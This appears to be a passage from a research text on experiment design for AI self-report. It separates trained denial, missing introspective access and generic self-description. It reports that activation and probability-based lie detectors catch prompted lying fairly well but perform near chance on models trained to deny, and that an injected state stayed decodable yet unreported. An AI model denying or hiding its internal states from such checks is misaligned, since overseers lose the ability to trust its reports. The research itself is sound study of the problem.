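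The harmless traits help distinguish the two causes only if trained denial doesn't extend to them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes trained denial as a response to whatever class of questions the training covered. If the training penalized every unusual claim the model made about itself, it would deny harmless traits too. The first column would then read "low" for trained denial, and only the internal measure would distinguish it from missing access.

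That measure is the hardest part of the design to get right. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors that read activations or word probabilities. The detectors' median accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to deny, where 0.50 is chance. Finding the trait somewhere in the network is not enough either, because the pain state that Ferrara injected was decodable and the model still did not report it.

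Missing access and generic self-description can be told apart only through questions about how the model differs from other assistants. If a model that describes itself generically also lacks access, those questions can't separate the two either.
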